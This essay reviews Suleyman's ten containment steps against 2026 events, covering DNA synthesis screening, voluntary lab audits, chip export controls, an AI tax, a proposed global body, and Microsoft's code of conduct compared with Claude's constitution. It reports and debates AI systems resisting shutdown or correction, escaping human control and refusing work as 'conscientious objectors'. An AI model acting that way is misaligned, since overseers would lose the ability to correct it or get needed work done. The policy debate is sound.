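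One weakness of the ratings is that Anthropic is grading its own products. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted that the rating depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for the higher threshold since the one Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Testing by hand is slow and expensive, which is a problem when new models arrive every few months.

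Anthropic has already imposed some of the restrictions that Suleyman asked for, and their drawbacks are much as he predicted. It gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, a model for general use. Dangerous requests can look like ordinary research, so a block that broad also shuts out honest biologists. But a company can impose such restrictions only while it controls the model.

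### Screening orders for DNA

An AI model cannot make a virus by itself. Someone has to obtain physical DNA, and many laboratories order it from specialist suppliers, which gives governments another place to intervene. Screening an order means checking whether it matches a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

The United States has gone back and forth on making screening compulsory. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement for federally funded researchers under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A 2025 executive order overrode that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain.

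The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. The machines must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

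These rules are much stronger than a voluntary code, and they deal with the garage machines from the seminar story better than the old rules did. But they do not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore them, and may save money by doing so. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier.

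In June 2026, Suleyman, who has headed Microsoft AI since 2024, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for mandatory screening in an open letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). American DNA manufacturers signed too, which makes sense because a universal rule would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. The rule is also easier for AI companies to support than controls on their own products.

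Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins also argues that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep access to the US market. They would have more reason to do so if the standards applied to the whole market.

### The five-year forecast

Bartlett suggested that a child in Russia could download an "incredibly harmful" AI within five years, and Suleyman agreed. That period ends in September 2028. Neither limited the claim to biology or said what would count as incredibly harmful.

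The forecast has arguably already come true for cyberattacks, since an open-weight model has produced working attacks on Firefox. It is harder to judge for biology. If open-weight models are only months behind in biology, as they are in general capability, a downloadable model comparable to those Anthropic now restricts could appear well before the deadline. The child would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and most of the beginners in the trial failed even when they were given the equipment and materials. DNA suppliers would be well placed to stop him, but the new American rules apply to buyers with US federal research money, which he would not have.

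## What measures did he propose, and what has become of them?

*The Coming Wave* ends with ten steps towards containment. Suleyman and Bhaskar picture them as concentric circles, starting with the few people who build the technology and ending with everyone:

1. Technical safety: an "Apollo program" of research, and a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: outsiders check that safety measures work.
3. Choke points: governments use bottlenecks in the supply chain to buy time.
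4. Makers: critics of technology help to build it.
5. Businesses: companies join profit to a social purpose.
6. Government: states build technology themselves, license powerful systems and tax automation.
7. Alliances: countries agree on common limits, as they did for nuclear weapons.
8. Culture: developers share their failures openly.
9. Movements: the public puts pressure on everyone else.
10. Coherence: the other nine steps work together.

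Bartlett covered only part of the list. He read out the first two steps, asked Suleyman to explain the third, then skipped to the taxes in the sixth. Suleyman had described a global body a few minutes earlier. In the United States, controls on chips are now law and outside audits are a voluntary promise. The tax and the global body have progressed much less.

### Outside audits

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on AI safety. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

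According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has promised that by 31 December it will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

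This is real progress on Suleyman's second step, but a company can hire an auditor without passing an audit. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law specifies what those auditors must examine, and regulators can punish careless ones. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents.

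The timing of an audit matters most for open-weight models, which Bartlett had in mind when he read out this step. An audit is most useful before such a model is released, while the developer still controls it.

Microsoft, where Suleyman now runs AI development, did not sign the accord. Two weeks before the signing, in an interview reported in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), he had called for companies to disclose to "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. He would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just promised independent evaluators permanent access to his company, on the same terms as employees. Suleyman replied that the industry had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral party, define the job, set a start date and settle the details with regulators. Those are fair questions,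 but Amodei's promise shows that a company can let evaluators in before all of them are answered.

### Choke points

One of the two choke points Suleyman described to Bartlett was the physical cables of the internet, where governments can monitor and control traffic. Such controls would do little against small open-weight models, because a model with three billion parameters takes up about six gigabytes, roughly the size of a high-definition film, and anyone can encrypt it before sending it.

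The other was advanced chips, which are much easier to control because few companies can make them. Suleyman said governments "can, should, and are restricting" access to them. The United States had limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a month after the interview, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The deal suggests that slowing China down was not the government's main priority.

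The remaining curbs are law, and an exporter who deliberately breaks them can go to prison. Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips so that it can enforce the curbs, according to a headline published alongside The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). If a country on the supply route does not know who is importing the chips, some are probably getting past the choke point.

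These controls are also hard to reconcile with Suleyman's other remarks to Bartlett. He complained that people had started treating China as "this new evil" and said such talk could only lead to conflict. Yet the choke point he praised is largely an American measure against China. It may gain time, but it also gives China a strong reason to produce its own chips and makes the cooperation he wants harder to achieve.

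### Taxing AI companies

Bartlett introduced the proposed tax as a way to pay for retraining and education, but objected that he would move his company to Dubai or Portugal to avoid it. Suleyman defended the tax by saying, "Taxing things slows them down". He accepted that some companies would leave and that the tax would need international coordination, but thought talent would keep the industry in the big cities for about ten years. He had moved from London to Silicon Valley himself because the best engineers were there.

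His own move supports both sides, since it shows that founders care about more than tax but will also move overseas for a business advantage.

A better answer to Bartlett is that a government can tax companies where their customers are. Britain did this in 2020 with a 2% tax on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company cannot escape such a tax by moving its head office. The book's proposed tax on automation could work similarly, because it would fall on businesses that replace workers with machines, wherever the machines' makers are based. But taxing use in one country would do little to slow the development of models sold everywhere else.

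The two purposes also conflict, because the more a tax slows AI down, the less money it raises for retraining. The United States shows little sign of adopting either version. None of the accord's commitments involves a tax, and an administration that prefers not to regulate AI companies is unlikely to tax them to slow them down.

### A body to "introduce friction"

Suleyman told Bartlett that no institution is responsible for the world's long-term stability. He wanted a "global technology stability function" that could slow a technology down when necessary, apply the precautionary principle and keep the peace. He compared it to the UN Security Council combined with the World Trade Organization, and thought the world had about 20 years to invent it. *The Coming Wave* also proposes an AI Audit Authority to monitor developments.

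The UN Security Council is a discouraging model because the United States and China, the two countries whose AI projects would most need slowing, can each veto its decisions. A body built the same way could restrain other countries but not the two in the lead.

Britain has proposed a looser agreement. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could create some friction, but only if a failed check had consequences. The Compact is still a plan to negotiate and has no members or powers.

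According to Herrera, Amodei suggested that democracies start more narrowly, by seeking agreements with authoritarian states on measures that benefit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be closer to the arms treaties that have partly worked, though much harder to verify than a limit on missiles.

### Are the proposals naive?

Carl Mitcham, a philosopher of technology, and Lukas Fuchs reviewed the book in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). They thought it made a compelling case that containment is not possible, but called many of its proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They doubted that any country or international body could detect dangerous AI projects around the world, and asked whether Suleyman was showing the pessimism aversion he warns others about.

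Mitcham and Fuchs's main example was the Apollo programme for AI safety. They borrowed the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was extremely difficult, but everyone agreed on what success would look like, and the moon did not change in response to the engineers' work. AI safety has no agreed definition of success, new models keep changing the problem, and the people involved have conflicting interests. Mitcham and Fuchs therefore called it a "wicked problem", one that more money and engineering cannot solve on their own.

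The criticism is right about safety as a whole, but parts of the work look much more like Apollo. A reliable off switch, for example, is an engineering goal, and researchers can test whether it works. More funding would help there even if it did nothing for diplomacy. Apollo is also a strange model because the United States paid for it to beat the Soviet Union, while Suleyman wants countries to stop racing.

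Suleyman agrees that no single measure is enough. He told Bartlett that containment "isn't going to happen without regulation" but that "regulation isn't enough", partly because the people writing the rules did not yet understand the details, and partly because good rules in Britain, Europe or the United States could not end the rivalry between countries. He also wanted public movements, a different culture among developers, and many people experimenting with ways to contain AI. In his January 2024 essay, he added that the measures must include licensing.

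This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a law would be enough, but it does not answer the charge of naivety, because adding more steps makes the plan harder to carry out. If success required all ten steps, and each had an independent 80% chance of working, the whole plan would have about an 11% chance. In practice the steps are not independent, and some could make up for failures in others. Suleyman and Bhaskar hope the steps will reinforce one another, but the tenth, coherence, mostly states that hope without explaining how to achieve it.

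### The critic as builder

Suleyman has tried two of the steps himself. The fourth is that credible critics must become practitioners, and he gave essentially this answer when Bartlett asked why he had started an AI company despite his fears. He said the best way to show how to build safe, contained AI was to experiment with it, and that critics who stood back would leave the decisions to rival governments and to companies that put profit above everything else. He admitted that the position was "full of contradictions".

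Suleyman told Wiblin that one company cannot prevent a technology. It might still influence what form the technology takes, but it would need a way to influence its competitors, because making its own product safe does not make theirs safe.

Building AI models was also an expensive way to be a critic. Suleyman said that Inflection's $1.3 billion computer was the second largest supercomputer in the world, at least for the next six months. Few critics could follow his example, and anyone who does gains a large financial interest in the technology they are criticising. There are cheaper ways to be a practitioner, as the researchers who ran the biology trial showed when they produced useful evidence about AI's dangers without building a model.

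When Bartlett asked how much of his time he spent on containment, Suleyman answered "Basically all my time", saying that he learned models' limits by building them. He may have been sincere, but his answer makes the fourth step almost impossible to fail, since any work on a more powerful model would count as work on containing it.

Inflection offered a clearer test of the fifth step, joining profit to purpose. It was a public benefit corporation, which Suleyman described as legally obliged to balance profit against the company's effects on the rest of the world. He said that directors are liable if they fail to do so. That makes the duty sound stronger than it usually is. Under Delaware's law, the best-known version, directors must balance these interests, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to, so someone harmed by the company's product cannot sue under that duty.

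Suleyman had called the structure a small step and not a panacea, and it did not keep Inflection together for long. In March 2024, ten months after Inflection launched Pi, Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. The duty to balance profit and purpose applied to Inflection's directors and did not transfer to Microsoft, an ordinary company, when the employees moved there.

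At Microsoft he gained far more resources. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", AI with superhuman abilities that works only for people. *Microsoft AI says it’ll make superintelligent AI that won’t be terrible* (Roth, 2025) quotes his promise that it would not be an unbounded entity "with high degrees of autonomy". The following month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us", a position he called novel in the industry (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025).

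### Autonomy, then and now

Suleyman told Bartlett that autonomy was an AI capability "that we should not be pursuing". When Bartlett asked about driverless cars, Suleyman made an exception for them because they operate in a limited physical space and engineers can repeatedly check that they behave as intended. He was mainly objecting to AI that improves itself without human oversight and weapons that kill without a human making the decision.

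He also looked forward to some autonomous systems. *The Coming Wave* uses the term "artificial capable intelligence" for AI that can achieve a range of complicated goals with little supervision. In his January 2024 essay, Suleyman predicted that such systems would organise birthday parties and run entire lines of business. He expected them to spread "rapidly and irreversibly" and to bring enormous economic growth. An AI that runs a line of business would seem to need the capability that he had told Bartlett nobody should pursue.

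Microsoft now builds such systems. AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, are an ordinary part of its business. Suleyman's unit offers an "agentic" coding model inside GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, and the company's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes tools for testing the quality and safety of agents. Microsoft treats greater autonomy as a risk to measure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes checks on whether a model can do expert-level work, including AI research, on its own and whether it could undermine human control.

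Suleyman now opposes *total* autonomy. Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* reports he told Semafor that humanist superintelligence cannot have total autonomy, the capacity to improve itself, or the ability to set its own goals. The limit on self-improvement is hard to apply. A coding agent that helps engineers build the next model is not improving itself without oversight, as long as the engineers properly review its work. As they review less of it, the system moves gradually towards what Suleyman opposed in 2023, possibly without any single step that looks like a breach.

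Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, is an attempt to write the limits down. The 37-page code will guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, reported from Reuters). The last rule is sensible because it means a model that breaks the code to finish a task has failed the task. But the code is a company's policy for its own products, which Microsoft can change, and writing down a rule does not guarantee that training will make a model follow it.

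On 30 November 2026 Suleyman went further, telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted by The News International. Almost everyone could agree with this, because it leaves open who has to prove what. It might mean that a company must stop until it can show that a model is safe, which is the precautionary principle he defended to Bartlett, or that a company can carry on until someone shows that the model is unsafe. These rules would lead to very different decisions about a model whose safety nobody can yet establish.

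Suleyman still insists on human control and opposes AI that improves itself unsupervised. He has narrowed his objection to autonomy so that it leaves room for the agents Microsoft sells. He no longer works within a public benefit structure. In practice, he has also moved away from his aim of cutting the number of actors with the most dangerous systems "to an absolute minimum", since his team at Microsoft is one more group trying to build superintelligence.

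### The disagreement with Anthropic

Two days after publishing the draft code, Suleyman criticised how Anthropic trains its model, Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reported Suleyman's argument that Anthropic teaches Claude that it may be conscious and deserve independent agency. He thinks an AI that believes its welfare and rights are under attack could become impossible to control. He also objected to a passage in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The passage says Claude should feel free to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help the company.

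In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic also asks the model to give general priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during this period of AI development, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown. After such a refusal, people can still overrule the model, retrain it or do the job another way, but refusals become a bigger obstacle as companies hand more of their work to AI.

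Suleyman's worry about control is plausible, but it depends on how training affects behaviour. Researchers could test it by training similar models with and without ideas about their own welfare, then comparing how they respond to shutdown. Models might still pick up those ideas when they are left out, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people defending their interests. Similarly, Anthropic describes Claude in human terms partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, and Microsoft's code has the same problem.

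Both sides have commercial interests here. Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, but Suleyman said in June that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models. Still, when Anthropic's Amodei said in November that AI must answer to democracy, Suleyman agreed with the broad principle, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

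They differ most over how far a model should act on its own ethical judgement. Microsoft's draft relies on a chain of command and a set of constraints, which should make its models more predictable. But the people at the top of the chain may give a harmful order that the constraints do not cover. A model that always obeys would also add to the danger of concentrated power, which Suleyman had raised with Wiblin.
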